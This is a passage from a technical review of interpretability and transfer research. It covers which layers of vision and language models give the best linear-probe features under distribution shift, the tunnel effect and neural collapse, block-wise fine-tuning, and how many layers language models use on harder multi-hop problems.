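The gains fall steadily as the number of tokens rises, and this time the pattern holds for the share of errors removed as well as for percentage points. However, with only four families, there is a 1 in 24 chance of getting this exact order at random. The order also depends on measuring pretraining in tokens rather than images. DINOv2 and DINOv3 process ten crops of each image, which adds tokens without adding new pictures. Odonnat and colleagues reason that a model with more pretraining is more likely to have seen something similar to the test images, and the number of images seems at least as relevant to that as the number of tokens. Measured in images, AIMv2 has had by far the most pretraining, but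 its gain is larger than DINOv3's.

Model size had no significant effect on the gain within any family, although each family had only three or four sizes to compare. The families differ in their training methods and in the quality and variety of their data. Odonnat and colleagues call their findings on difficulty, corruption and pretraining scale "observational, not causal", which is more cautious than the March paper's position. Testing the causal claim would require varying the pretraining data while keeping the model and training method the same, for example by training two copies of a model, one with drawings and one without, and probing both on Quickdraw.

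The comparison counts against autoregression as the main explanation in vision. At 307 million parameters, the average joint gain was 4.4 points for the supervised ViT and 1.8 for the autoregressive AIMv2. On Quickdraw, intermediate layers were substantially better than the final layer in all four families. AIMv2 is an imperfect test of Skean and colleagues' claim, because it is a later model than AIM and its image patches can all attend to one another at inference.

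### The best vision features are often in the final layer

Both studies by Odonnat and co-authors found that the usual probe location is a poor choice, but in vision the better location is often outside the middle layers. In the larger study, the feedforward activation (the widened vector after the non-linear function) was the best module in 64.8% of the 270 combinations of model and dataset, while the residual stream was best in only 5.9%. The best depth varied between datasets, but was most often the final layer.

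The March paper found the activation best only in intermediate layers, with a steep drop near the end. This now looks peculiar to the model it used. In the larger study, probing the final activation of the same 86-million-parameter ViT lowered average accuracy from 61.8% to 55.2%, but in the next larger ViT (307 million parameters) it raised accuracy by 2.3 points. The final activation beat the baseline in 63.7% of all 270 combinations. For the four models with 307 million parameters, it did so in 25 of 28 tests on DomainNet, which includes sketches and paintings, and WILDS, a collection of datasets with natural shifts, with an average gain of 1.8 points across the 28 tests.

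So a final layer can contain better features than it passes on. One possible reason is that the activation vector is usually wider than the residual stream, often four times as wide, which gives the probe more numbers to work with. Odonnat and colleagues tested this by probing the vector just before the non-linear function, which is as wide as the activation vector. Those probes did slightly worse than probes on the residual stream in all four of the 307-million-parameter models. They conclude that greater width alone can't explain the activation's advantage.

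This control rules out the number of entries as the source of the advantage, but not the number of independent features. The vector before the non-linear function is a linear map of the normalised vector that enters the feedforward part of the layer. Suppose the normalised vector has 1,024 entries and the map expands it to 4,096. The 4,096 numbers are all weighted sums of the same 1,024, so a linear probe can't extract anything from them that it couldn't have extracted before the map. The non-linear function removes this restriction, so the activation can contain up to 4,096 independent features. A useful further test would be to pass the final residual stream through a random wide layer with a non-linear function and probe the result. If this matched the real activation, the advantage would come from a more flexible probe; otherwise, it would depend on what the model had learned.

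### Language models at 60% depth

Depth mattered more in the language models than in the vision models. The layer gain was at least as large as the module gain in all but one of the nine language models, and the best depth was near 50% for Llama3 and Gemma3 and around 70% for Qwen3. This supports Skean and colleagues' finding that the middle layers of a language model are good to probe. In eight of the nine models, the best module was the second normalisation, just before the feedforward part of the layer.

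Odonnat and colleagues propose a fixed rule for each kind of model, so that users can avoid a search. For vision it is the final feedforward activation, and for language it is the second normalisation at 60% depth. The table gives the share of the joint gain that each strategy recovers on average:

| Strategy | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Best layer of the residual stream | 31.9% | 39.3% |
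| Fixed rule | 41.9% | 86.0% |
| Best layer of the preferred module | 78.1% | 99.8% |

The language rule raised average accuracy by 2.44 points. The residual stream at the same depth gained only about 0.5 points on average and lost 1.1 in the smallest Llama3 model. Even at each model's best layer, it gained only about one point. These gains are much smaller than those reported by Skean and colleagues, who used older models and mostly tasks without a trained classifier. For text classification, at least, just moving from the last layer to a middle one does not help much.

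Odonnat and colleagues chose both rules after seeing which locations did best on the same models and tasks, so the percentages may be somewhat optimistic for new models or tasks. This risk seems small for language, because the best depth always fell between roughly 50% and 70%.

It is less clear why normalisation helps so much. It brings each token's vector to a standard scale and then multiplies every entry by a learned constant, which adds no information about the text. However, it does change the average over tokens, which the longest vectors would otherwise dominate. It may also make the probe easier to fit. In the vision experiments, Odonnat and colleagues rescaled every feature before fitting the probe, but the benchmark procedure they describe for language has no such step and allows only 8 to 16 training examples per label and at most 100 steps of fitting. Some of the two-point difference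 between the normalised vector and the residual stream could therefore come from the probe's fit. Normalising the residual stream in the same way before probing would show how much.

Odonnat and colleagues do not report any relation between gain and shift for the language models. A rough calculation from their published results gives a rank correlation of only about 0.16 between baseline error and the fixed rule's average gain across the 24 text tasks. For the fixed vision rule, the correlation is about 0.53 across the 18 image datasets and the four models with 307 million parameters. Two of the hardest text tasks are news classification in Tswana and Zulu, languages that are probably rare in pretraining data. The rule lost 0.3 points on Tswana and gained 1.1 on Zulu. Text tasks can be hard for reasons other than shift, so this doesn't show that shift is irrelevant in language models, but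 there is no sign so far that the link between difficulty and gain in vision carries over to text.

### Combining several layers

Someone with a new dataset could avoid choosing a single layer by giving the probe all of them. A combined linear probe computes

W_1 h_1 + W_2 h_2 + … + W_L h_L + b

with a separate set of weights W_l for each layer. A probe on one layer is the special case in which all the other weights are zero. The combined probe can also subtract neighbouring vectors to isolate what each layer added. In the toy model of colour and shape, a combined probe fitted on shifted images would reach 75% without anyone having to choose layer 1, but one fitted on the original training images would still score 50%.

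The drawback is that the probe has many weights to fit. A model with 24 layers and 1,024 entries per layer gives it 24,576 inputs, so with few labelled examples it can easily fit accidental patterns. Methods differ mainly in how they limit this overfitting. Head2Toe, which Evci and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses the new task's labels to select useful features from throughout the network. According to Odonnat and colleagues, it brought larger improvements for tasks further from the pretraining data, so researchers had noticed a link between distance and the value of intermediate features well before the recent dispute. Evci and colleagues also found that the larger number of features did not by itself explain the improvement.

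The more recent *Attentive Multi-Layer Fusion for Vision Transformers* (Ciernik, Morik and colleagues, 2026) applies attention across all the layers. The attention weights depend on each image's vectors, so the mix of layers can vary between images, whereas Head2Toe's selection is the same for every image in a dataset. This could help when a dataset contains both clean and corrupted images, since the best layers may differ between the two.

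Odonnat and colleagues did not compare either method with their best single locations. They suggest that their results could help designers decide which modules to include, because most methods that combine layers use only the residual stream. Combined probes are less useful for locating information. Neighbouring layers share most of the residual stream, so shifting a probe's weight from one layer to the next often has little effect on its predictions. A large weight on layer 12 therefore doesn't mean that layer 11 lacked the information.

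## Training experiments on compression and adaptation by layer

The models in the previous section differ in many ways, so it is hard to say why their late layers do worse on some data. Researchers can narrow down the cause by training networks and changing one thing at a time, such as the number of classes or the block of layers they retrain. Much of this work tests an explanation based on compression.

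On this account, the early layers of a classifier separate the training classes until a linear probe can tell them apart. The later layers then move the representations in each class closer to their average and discard differences that don't affect the training labels. A network trained to tell cats from dogs doesn't need information about breed, so a probe for breed may be more accurate on an earlier layer than on the last one.

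### Neural collapse

Neural collapse is the extreme form of this compression. The vectors of each class gather around a single mean, the class means spread as far apart as possible, and the weights of the output head line up with those means (*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, 2025).

The arrangement of the means follows from a short calculation. Take C classes and subtract the overall average from their means, so that the means sum to zero. In full collapse they all have the same length r, and every pair meets at the same angle θ. The squared length of their sum is then

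C r² + C(C − 1) r² cos θ = 0

which gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1). With ten classes the angle is about 96 degrees. Because the ten means sum to zero, they span only nine dimensions, even in a layer that outputs 512 numbers.

Researchers first studied neural collapse in the last hidden layer and later found weaker versions of it in earlier layers. Most of the experiments use image classifiers, but *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (2025) argues on theoretical grounds that collapse is also optimal in deep regularized transformers. Training doesn't always reach the optimal solution, so this doesn't establish how far real transformers collapse.

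Collapse also describes how the network represents its training images. The network could in principle keep all the detail in an image from a class it never saw, so a separate test is needed to show whether collapse harms its representations of other data.

### The tunnel effect

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained three kinds of image classifier: plain feedforward networks (MLPs), VGGs (an older design without residual connections) and ResNets. At every layer they measured the accuracy of a linear probe and the numerical rank of the layer's vectors, which is roughly the number of directions in which the vectors vary appreciably. They computed the rank by counting the singular values of the vectors' covariance matrix that were above a thousandth of the largest. For example, singular values of 100, 20, 1 and 0.05 would give a threshold of 0.1 and a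 rank of 3.

Probes on the training classes reached nearly their full accuracy well before the end of the network. The table gives the first layer at which a probe had 95% of the network's final accuracy:

| Network | Layers | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 13 | layer 4 | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | layer 7 | layer 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | layer 20 | layer 29 |

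Masarczyk and colleagues call the layers up to this point the extractor and the remaining layers the tunnel. In VGG-19's tunnel, images of the same class moved closer together and the class centres moved further apart. The rank fell to about the number of classes, as it does in neural collapse.

They then fitted new probes on ten classes from CIFAR-100, using the networks trained on CIFAR-10. In most cases accuracy peaked at the last layer before the tunnel and then fell along with the rank. Networks trained on fewer classes had longer tunnels, and their accuracy dropped at an earlier layer. Making an MLP deeper did not lengthen its extractor, so all the extra layers became part of the tunnel.

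In these experiments, "out-of-distribution" means new classes, where compression should do the most damage. It should do less damage when the shift is something like fog on a picture of a ship, because the label is still "ship" and training rewards keeping the features that identify ships.

As with Skean and colleagues' entropy measure, a correlation across the layers of the same networks doesn't show that the fall in rank causes the fall in accuracy. Low numerical rank also doesn't prove that information has been lost. A direction with variance just below the threshold doesn't count towards the rank, but a linear probe can still use it by giving it a large weight.

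### Changing the amount of compression

A later experiment manipulated compression directly. The softmax function turns the output head's scores e_1, e_2, … into probabilities:

p_i = exp(e_i / T) / Σ_k exp(e_k / T)

Raising the temperature T or shrinking the scores makes the probabilities more even. In *Unpacking Softmax*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025) trained networks whose scores started out unusually small. Such a network must increase its scores a great deal to make confident predictions. They found that it does this by aligning a few dominant directions across successive layers. Each layer amplifies these directions much more than the others, so the rank falls.

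The compressed networks were often about as accurate as ordinary ones on their own task, but their final layers were worse for OOD data. Below, "OOD loss" is the normalised gap in OOD probe accuracy between the best layer and the final layer, and "rank" is the numerical rank of the head's scores.

| Network and training data | OOD loss, ordinary | OOD loss, compressed | Rank, ordinary | Rank, compressed |
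|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 29% | 54% | 9 | 9 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | 16% | 51% | 99 | 72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1k | 5% | 22% | 947 | 128 |

This is better evidence than the correlation across layers, because both networks in each row have the same architecture and training data. But small initial scores affect all of training, so compression may not be the only thing that changed. On CIFAR-10, the OOD loss nearly doubled while the rank stayed at 9. That rank can't exceed ten with ten classes, so it's probably too coarse to show compression inside the network.

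### Whether the tunnel does any work

A probe at layer 7 was almost as accurate as the whole network, but the network still needed the tunnel, the layers above it. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, the network's performance got much worse, even though training had changed those weights only slightly. The probe was a new classifier, whereas the network's own head depended on the tunnel's output.

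Researchers disagree about how specific the tunnel is to its task. Masarczyk and colleagues trained a VGG-19 on half the CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other half, saving the network after each stage. Swapping the two tunnels did not reduce accuracy. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024) repeated the procedure in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* with a ResNet-18 and ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes. When they joined the first extractor to the second tunnel, accuracy on the first task fell from 64.0% to 37.6% with small images and from 74.4% to 54.3% with large ones.

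Harun and colleagues conclude that essential learning took place in the tunnel. A simpler possibility is that the second tunnel had adapted to the second extractor and no longer fitted the first. In either case, changes in the later layers affected the output, so the CIFAR-10 result does not hold in general.

### What strengthens or weakens the effect

The swapping experiment was a small part of Harun and colleagues' study. They trained 64 networks, 52 of them on ImageNet-100 and the rest on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, and fitted 8,604 linear probes. Their main measure for each OOD dataset is the share of accuracy retained,

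r = 100 × a_p / a_m

where a_p is the probe's accuracy at the penultimate layer and a_m is its accuracy at the best layer. They averaged r over eight OOD datasets and called a tunnel strong if the network retained less than 80%. By this standard 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones and 4 had practically none.

Some of their comparisons change one variable and hold the others fixed:

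| Change | Retained before | Retained after |
|---|---|---|
| Add random crops and flips to training | 64.3% | 78.4% |
| Stop a VGG from shrinking images in its first two stages | 64.9% | 84.4% |
| Lengthen a VGG from 11 to 17 layers | 89.2% | 69.4% |

The number of training classes had the greatest effect on retention in the overall analysis. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, dividing it among more classes (10, 50 or 100) greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, increasing the number of images per class from 100 to 700 made relatively little difference. This fits the compression account well, since a network that must distinguish more classes can discard less information.

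Masarczyk and colleagues had suspected overparameterisation, meaning many more parameters than training images, but Harun and colleagues give it a minor role. In their paired test, retention was 87.2% for an 11-layer VGG with about 75 parameters per training image and 62.8% for a 34-layer ResNet with about 168. The networks also differ in depth and design, so the higher ratio may not explain the whole drop.

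Higher image resolution seems to have improved features throughout the network more than it shortened the tunnel. Harun and colleagues report effect sizes on a scale from 0 (no difference) to 1 (no overlap). Moving from 32-pixel to 224-pixel images had an effect of 0.20 on retention but 0.63 on a score that combines accuracy on the training task and on OOD data. Retention alone does not measure this improvement, because a network whose features are poor at every layer can still retain 100%.

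Harun and colleagues' analysis found that the choice between a vision transformer and a convolutional network mattered least of the eight variables. This is reason to doubt that attention explains why Uselis and Oh's vision transformers gained so little from earlier layers. Harun and colleagues also probed eight widely used models pretrained on ImageNet-1k, including four vision transformers. Only the two ResNet-50s had tunnels, and these were weak.

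They therefore revised the hypothesis to say that the length of the extractor is proportional to the diversity of the training data, and that the tunnel disappears with enough diversity. Their experiments support the claim that more diverse training data lengthens the extractor, but without a single measure of diversity, they can't test whether the relation is proportional.

### Probes before and after finetuning

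The revised hypothesis seems to conflict with the results for pretrained vision transformers in the previous section. ImageNet-21K has about 21,000 classes, far more than ImageNet-1k, yet the middle layers of a transformer pretrained on it worked better for noisy CIFAR-10 images. One reason may be that Harun and colleagues used mostly clean photographs of objects and animals as OOD data. Their threshold also misses small losses. A model whose accuracy falls from 80% at its best layer to 76% at the penultimate layer keeps 95% of its best accuracy, so it has no tunnel by their definition.

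Odonnat and colleagues tested how finetuning on the new data changes this same 86-million-parameter transformer. They probed the residual stream after every layer, before and after finetuning the model on one of four datasets: the flower photographs, ordinary CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 with severely altered contrast or speckle noise. They finetuned on each dataset with four learning rates and three random seeds.

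Before finetuning, the middle layers' advantage was largest on the noisy images. After finetuning, accuracy increased with depth through the final layers on all four datasets. The finetuned models scored 97.2% on the contrast images and 89.6% on the noisy ones.

The same architecture produced good final vectors for noisy images once it had trained on them, so the late layers' weakness was not a fixed consequence of their depth. This suggests that late layers specialise in whatever data and labels they were last trained on. The tunnel experiments support this, since the final layers of networks trained on CIFAR-10 worked well for CIFAR-10 but poorly for new classes.

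The experiment's design partly guarantees the rise in final-layer probe accuracy after finetuning, because finetuning trains a linear head on that layer to predict the same labels as the probe. It would be more informative to also probe the finetuned model on its old ImageNet classes. If accuracy on those classes had fallen in the final layers but not in the middle layers, that would be evidence that the late layers had replaced one specialisation with another. The experiment also doesn't identify the mechanism, because it compares probe accuracies without tracking rank or the spread within each class.

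A late layer could also damage unfamiliar inputs without having compressed anything during training. *TAPIOCA* (2026) examines why removing certain layers can improve a transformer's results on OOD data. For each layer, it measures the gain, ‖y‖/‖x‖, where x is the vector entering the layer and y the vector leaving it, and finds the matrix that best predicts y from x on a given dataset. One layer made only mild changes to inputs close to the training distribution, but on inputs far from it, the same layer had a much larger gain, concentrated in a few directions. The vectors leaving such a layer may look compressed because unfamiliar inputs happen to point in directions that the layer amplifies.

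The gain is the more convincing of the two measurements. W may be concentrated partly because of the inputs. If the unfamiliar vectors vary in only a few directions, they can't be used to estimate what the layer does in the others.

### Retraining one block at a time

Researchers retrain parts of a model to test where changing the weights can restore performance. Lee and colleagues update one block and freeze the rest, a method they call surgical fine-tuning. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, they retrained each block separately on 1,000 labelled images.

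The table below gives accuracy on held-out shifted data. Living-17 and Entity-30 keep the original classes but change what each class contains, for example, by replacing the vegetables seen in training with other vegetables.

| Dataset | No retraining | Whole network | Best block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | first |
| ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | first |
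| Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | middle |
| Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | middle |
| CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | last layer |
| Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | last layer |
| CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | last layer |

In all seven cases, updating one block beat updating the whole network, although the difference on Living-17 is within the margin of error. Lee and colleagues attribute the advantage to the small amount of shifted data. Updating all the weights may cause the network to overfit a thousand images and lose useful things it had learned. On CIFAR-10-C, the gap between updating the first block and updating the whole network shrank as they added data, which supports this explanation.

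They also prove a simple version of the pattern for a two-layer network, f(x) = vᵀφ(Bx), where B is the first layer's weight matrix, v holds the output weights, and φ sets negative numbers to zero. Suppose a corruption multiplies every input by an invertible matrix A. Replacing B with BA⁻¹ restores the old output exactly, because BA⁻¹(Ax) = Bx. Changing v may not be enough, since the old B can miss directions that matter in the corrupted inputs. Now suppose the inputs stay the same and every target changes sign. Replacing v with −v solves the problem. Changing B may not, because if all the entries of v are positive, no B can make the output negative.

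Adapting early layers also worked best for corrupted images when no labels were available. Lee and colleagues used a method that adjusts the weights for each new image to make the network's averaged predictions more confident. When they let the changes accumulate over ImageNet-C, adapting only the first block raised accuracy from 46.5% to 49.0%, while adapting the whole network reduced it to 1.8%.

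These results do not contradict the probing experiments, where layers near the end of a ResNet gave the best results on CIFAR-10-C. A probe can only use the vectors that the frozen network produces from a corrupted image, while retraining the first block can make those vectors resemble the ones from clean images. The later layers can then process them as before, so their specialisation is an advantage.

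### Choosing a block from its gradients

Trying every block takes as many training runs as there are blocks. Lee and colleagues therefore tested a rule based on the relative gradient norm of each set of weights,

RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

where θ contains the weights and g is the gradient of the loss on the shifted data. A high value means that an ordinary gradient step would change those weights by a large proportion of their size. The rule, called Auto-RGN, rescales these values to lie between 0 and 1 at each pass through the data and multiplies the learning rate by them. Weights with low values hardly move.

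Auto-RGN matched or beat full retraining on all seven datasets, but fell short of the best single block on six. The largest gap was on CIFAR-Flip, where it reached 87.7%, compared with 93.8% for retraining only the last layer. A gradient describes only the effect of small changes from the current weights, so it can be a poor guide when adaptation requires a large change. A second rule, which freezes weights whose gradients vary too much between images, reached only 17.3% on CIFAR-Flip.

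### Tests on transformers

Lee and colleagues ran their own transformer experiments on CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, using two datasets with natural shifts. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from different hospitals, and FMoW contains satellite images from different regions and years.

| Retrained part | Camelyon17 | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 35.5% |
| Everything | 92.3% | 38.9% |
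| Patch embedding | 95.6% | 36.0% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 39.8% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 44.9% |
| Last layer | 90.1% | 36.9% |

The embedding, which turns patches into vectors, was the best part to retrain for the hospital images. Lee and colleagues compare the differences between hospitals to image corruption because those differences include changes in lighting. For the satellite images, whose buildings differ in shape and spacing, the last three blocks were best. This agrees with the ResNet pattern, but the researchers classified the two shifts by intuition. The differences between blocks were also smaller with another optimiser, AdamW.

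The most direct recent test is on models that control robots. Syed, Jakobsson and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, studied five such models, with 93 million to 7 billion parameters, that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. They divided each model into three to six regions, such as the vision encoder, the language model and the part that produces actions. For a given shift they retrained one region at a time and measured how far its weights moved, relative to their original size:

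ρ = ‖θ_new − θ_old‖ / ‖θ_old‖

Changes in the scene's appearance affected the vision encoder most, and new instructions affected the language model most. New objects affected both the vision encoder and the action part. The pattern was the same in all five models. It resembles Lee and colleagues' finding, although it is unsurprising that new wording didn't mainly affect the vision encoder, which doesn't process the instruction.

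However, the two studies measure different things. Lee and colleagues looked for the block that restored the most accuracy, while ρ measures how far a region's weights moved. A region's weights could move far because the region was a bad place to fix the problem. Syed and colleagues therefore call ρ a proxy for the need to adapt, not a measure of causal necessity.

They also built a method that predicts ρ from ten unlabelled observations before any retraining. Its ranking of the regions had a median correlation of 0.91 with the true ranking, but this measure is coarse with so few regions, since swapping two neighbours in a ranking of four lowers the correlation to 0.8. A test on a real robot arm was more persuasive. They used the predictions to decide where to put a limited number of trainable weights. With 0.04% as many trainable parameters as full retraining, the arm succeeded in 21 of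 30 attempts with new instructions, compared with 22 for full retraining. In five scenes not used in retraining, it succeeded 11 to 23 times out of 30, compared with 2 to 11 times for the fully retrained model.

Evidence from ordinary language models is more scattered, and it mostly concerns teaching a model new behaviour, so it says little about input shift:

- *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) trained Llama3.1-8B to match human preferences. Tuning the bottom layers gave substantial improvements, while tuning the top layers gave little.
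- *LinguaMap* (2026) trained models to answer in the intended language. The last layer worked best for the 7.1-billion-parameter Bloom and the last two for Qwen-3-32B, but the comparison covered only groups of layers at the end of the model.
- *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compared base models with finetuned ones. Replacing early or late layers reduced performance, whereas replacing middle layers occasionally improved it slightly.

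So the best layers seem to depend on the task in language models too, but none of these experiments varies the type of shift while keeping the model and training method fixed. A closer equivalent of Lee and colleagues' study would retrain the same language model one block at a time, separately for misspelt text, an unfamiliar subject and reassigned labels.

### The best repair and the cause

It is tempting to use these results to locate the fault, so that if retraining the first block restores accuracy, the first block must have failed. Lee and colleagues ran an experiment that shows when this works. They damaged a trained ResNet by adding noise to the weights of one part, and then retrained each part in turn. The columns give the damaged part and the rows the retrained one:

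| Retrained | Block 1 damaged | Block 2 damaged | Block 3 damaged | Last layer damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 92.5% | 27.7% | 27.2% | 37.4% |
| Block 2 | 68.8% | 92.6% | 46.6% | 61.0% |
| Block 3 | 48.0% | 59.7% | 92.1% | 92.0% |
| Last layer | 33.7% | 34.8% | 62.0% | 91.8% |

When one of the three blocks was damaged, retraining that block worked best by a wide margin. When the last layer was damaged, retraining block 3 worked just as well as retraining the last layer, because block 3 was flexible enough to produce vectors that suited the faulty layer. Someone who saw only the 92.0% could easily conclude that block 3 was damaged, though it was intact. Retraining the last layer did not repair damage to block 3, because a linear layer can only reweight what block 3 gives it.

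Residual connections let one layer of a transformer compensate for an error introduced by another. Suppose layer 10 adds an unwanted vector e to the residual stream. Layer 12 can remove it by adding −e, if it can compute e from its input. Layer 8 can also add −e in advance, provided that this doesn't change what layers 9 and 10 add. The layer that looks best in an experiment depends on where the error arose, but also on the number of weights in each layer, the amount of data and the learning rate.

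Natural shifts also make it hard to identify which layers caused a failure, because no part of the network is damaged. The same weights worked on the training data and fail only in combination with the new inputs. In the two-layer example, the first layer is the easiest place to undo the corruption, but a program that cleaned the images before they reached the network would work equally well. A successful repair therefore shows only that changing a layer is enough to restore performance. Finding which layers produced the wrong answer requires intervening on the original model while it processes the shifted input.

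## Whether harder or unfamiliar inputs use more layers

A transformer runs all of its layers on every input, so it can't add layers for a hard question. The number of layers that affect the answer could still vary, and researchers call this number the effective depth. If the answer is fixed by layer 10 and the later layers only raise its probability, the effective depth on that question is about 10.

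It is reasonable to expect effective depth to rise with difficulty, because within one pass through the model, a layer can only build on results from lower layers. Five dependent steps should therefore take more layers than two. The same argument doesn't apply to unfamiliar inputs, because looking up a rare fact may take no more steps than looking up a common one. Most of the experiments below vary difficulty, and few vary familiarity separately.

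### How researchers measure depth use

A language model's output head normalises the final vector, multiplies it by a matrix W_U to give every token in the vocabulary a score, and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The logit lens applies the same steps to the vector after layer l:

p_l = softmax(W_U Norm(h_l))

The result is the prediction the model would make if the layers above l added nothing. If the right answer ranks first from layer 20 onwards, the model seems to have needed about 20 layers. However, training fits the head to final-layer vectors, so it may fail to decode an answer that an earlier layer already contains. The model may therefore have found the answer before layer 20 and only later converted it into a form the head can decode.

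Another measure is the size of each layer's update relative to the residual stream, ‖h_l − h_(l−1)‖ / ‖h_(l−1)‖. Researchers often add the cosine similarity between the update and the stream. A positive value suggests that the layer strengthens existing content, a negative value suggests that it erases some, and a value near zero suggests that it writes something new. Size is a rough guide to importance. The stream tends to grow as layers add to it, so an update of the same length has less effect in later layers. A small update can also reverse a close decision between two answers, while a large one may point in directions that have no effect on the output head's result.

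Skipping a layer, a form of ablation, tests how much that layer causally affects later layers' updates or the output. The test can understate the layer's importance if other layers compensate, or overstate it because later layers receive vectors unlike those in training. The result also depends on which tokens the researcher examines, because a layer's output at one token affects the prediction there and, through attention, the processing of later tokens.

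### Little sign of extra depth on harder problems

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, applied all three measures to Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. Their main experiments ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on ten problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Around the middle of the model, the layers' contributions shrank sharply and began to strengthen the existing stream instead of erasing parts of it. Skipping a layer in the second half barely changed how the model processed later tokens but did change its prediction at the current token. The logit lens predictions also began to approach the final prediction around the middle.

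The paper concludes that the second half of the layers mostly refines the probabilities for the next token and doesn't compute intermediate results for later use. Qwen 3 32B, one of the larger models, behaved differently. Its early layers seemed to work independently of one another, and it began to combine information across tokens only around layer 40.

To test whether harder problems draw on later layers, Csordás and colleagues reduced the skipping results to a single depth score. Let e_l be the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. The score is the average layer number, weighted by these effects:

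d = Σ l e_l / Σ e_l

The score is the average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect. For a three-layer model with effects of 4, 2 and 2, the score is 1.75. If the third layer's effect rises to 4, the score becomes 2. The score was flat across the difficulty levels of MATH, a set of competition problems, and across the number of hops in MQuAKE, whose questions require a chain of facts. Each difficulty level and number of hops was tested with 20 examples.

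This is evidence against a shift towards later layers, but the score could miss other increases in layer use. It stays the same if the effect of every layer doubles. It also counts only effects on later tokens, so it excludes a late layer's effect on predicting the next token.

### One puzzle, layer by layer

Curth and colleagues use family stories, which give more control over difficulty. Each sentence adds one relation to a chain of 2 to 10 hops, with no distracting detail. The answer is always one of 14 single-token words, such as "aunt" or "grandson". In one five-hop story, Stella is Kenneth's wife and Gregory's mother. Gregory has a son, Jim. Jim has a brother, Adrian, and Adrian has a brother, Juan. The model has to say what Juan is to Kenneth, which is "grandson".

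For the logit lens, Curth and colleagues use the model's output head to decode the vector at the last token of the unfinished sentence after each layer. They first add up the probabilities of all 14 family words. In every pretrained model, this total became high about two-thirds of the way up, which shows that the head could read the vectors by then, but not that the answer was right. They then check whether "grandson" is the most probable token overall, and whether it is the most probable of the 14 family words. If "grandson" first ranked first overall at layer 24, and the answer to a two-hop story did so at layer 20, that would suggest that the longer chain needed about four more layers.

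Patching follows a single relation through the model. The main patching tests used chains made up only of brothers and sisters, with one relation changed so that the answer became "uncle" or "aunt". At the changed word, a vector copied from the original run restores the original answer in the early layers, because the change has not yet affected other tokens. At the last token, the copy has no effect until information about the word has arrived there. For example, suppose the model's preference for the original answer is 4 in the original story, −2 in the changed one and 1 after a patch at the last token in layer 18. The recovery is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so by layer 18 the vector at the last token can restore half of the lost preference. In layers where recovery is low at both the changed word and the last token, the information is spread over other tokens.

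### Adaptive depth in pretrained models

Curth and colleagues tested pretrained models with up to 14 billion parameters and found limited evidence that they adjust how many layers they use to the input. In several of the larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, correct answers were readable with the lens several layers earlier for short stories than for long ones. Most of the smaller models showed no such difference, but they also performed poorly on the task.

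In the patching tests, information left the changed word at an earlier layer in longer stories. The researchers interpret this as the models using more layers to combine information across tokens. But these models process text from left to right, so a word's vectors can't depend on how many hops follow it. A longer story also has more later tokens that can take in information from the word at an early layer. The earlier departure may therefore reflect text length rather than an adjustment to difficulty. Information also reached the last token at an earlier layer in longer stories, but this difference disappeared when the researchers repeated the test with a wider range of relations.

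On ten-hop stories, Phi-4-Reasoning reached up to 50% accuracy at intermediate layers but only 10% at the final layer, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that post-training taught the model to expect a different format from the bare stories they gave it. If so, the late layers replaced correct answers because of the unfamiliar format rather than the difficulty of the question.

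### Why the two groups disagree

Single-token answers could explain part of the disagreement. When an answer has several tokens, the model may do most of its reasoning for the first one, and averaging over all of them hides this. For example, "York" is easy to predict after "New". The difficulty levels of MATH also differ in subject and wording as well as in the number of steps, so they may be too coarse to reveal a small trend. Curth and colleagues offer this explanation mainly for *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) by Hu, Zhou and Zhang, which also found no systematic link between difficulty and depth.

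They also repeated the measurements of contribution size and direction on their own puzzles. In most pretrained models, the later layers again contributed less, and the differences between short and long chains were small and inconsistent. Better control of the task therefore did not produce a clear trend in these measures, so the choice of measure probably matters too. Curth and colleagues' lens tracks how the answer forms at the last token, whereas Csordás and colleagues' depth score counts only what a layer contributes to later tokens. Both findings could be correct, since a model might settle on a hard answer in a later layer without producing more intermediate results for later tokens.

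### Fine-tuning and unseen chain lengths

Problems with more hops are harder, but they are probably also less familiar to a pretrained model, because long chains of relatives are probably rarer in ordinary text than short ones. Fine-tuning can reduce this difference in familiarity. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 stories, with equal shares of each length from either 2 to 5 or 2 to 10 hops, which made all lengths in the training range about equally familiar. They either updated the whole model or used LoRA, which froze the original weights and trained only small additions to the attention modules.

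Both kinds of model learned to solve new stories of the trained lengths, but they differed in other ways:

| | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Lens finds the answer later in longer stories | no | yes, especially in larger models |
| Patching shows more layers in use for longer stories | yes | yes, with more layers overall |
| Accuracy on 11 to 15 hops | holds up | falls |
| Ability to predict ordinary text | mostly kept, except in small Pythia models | lost |

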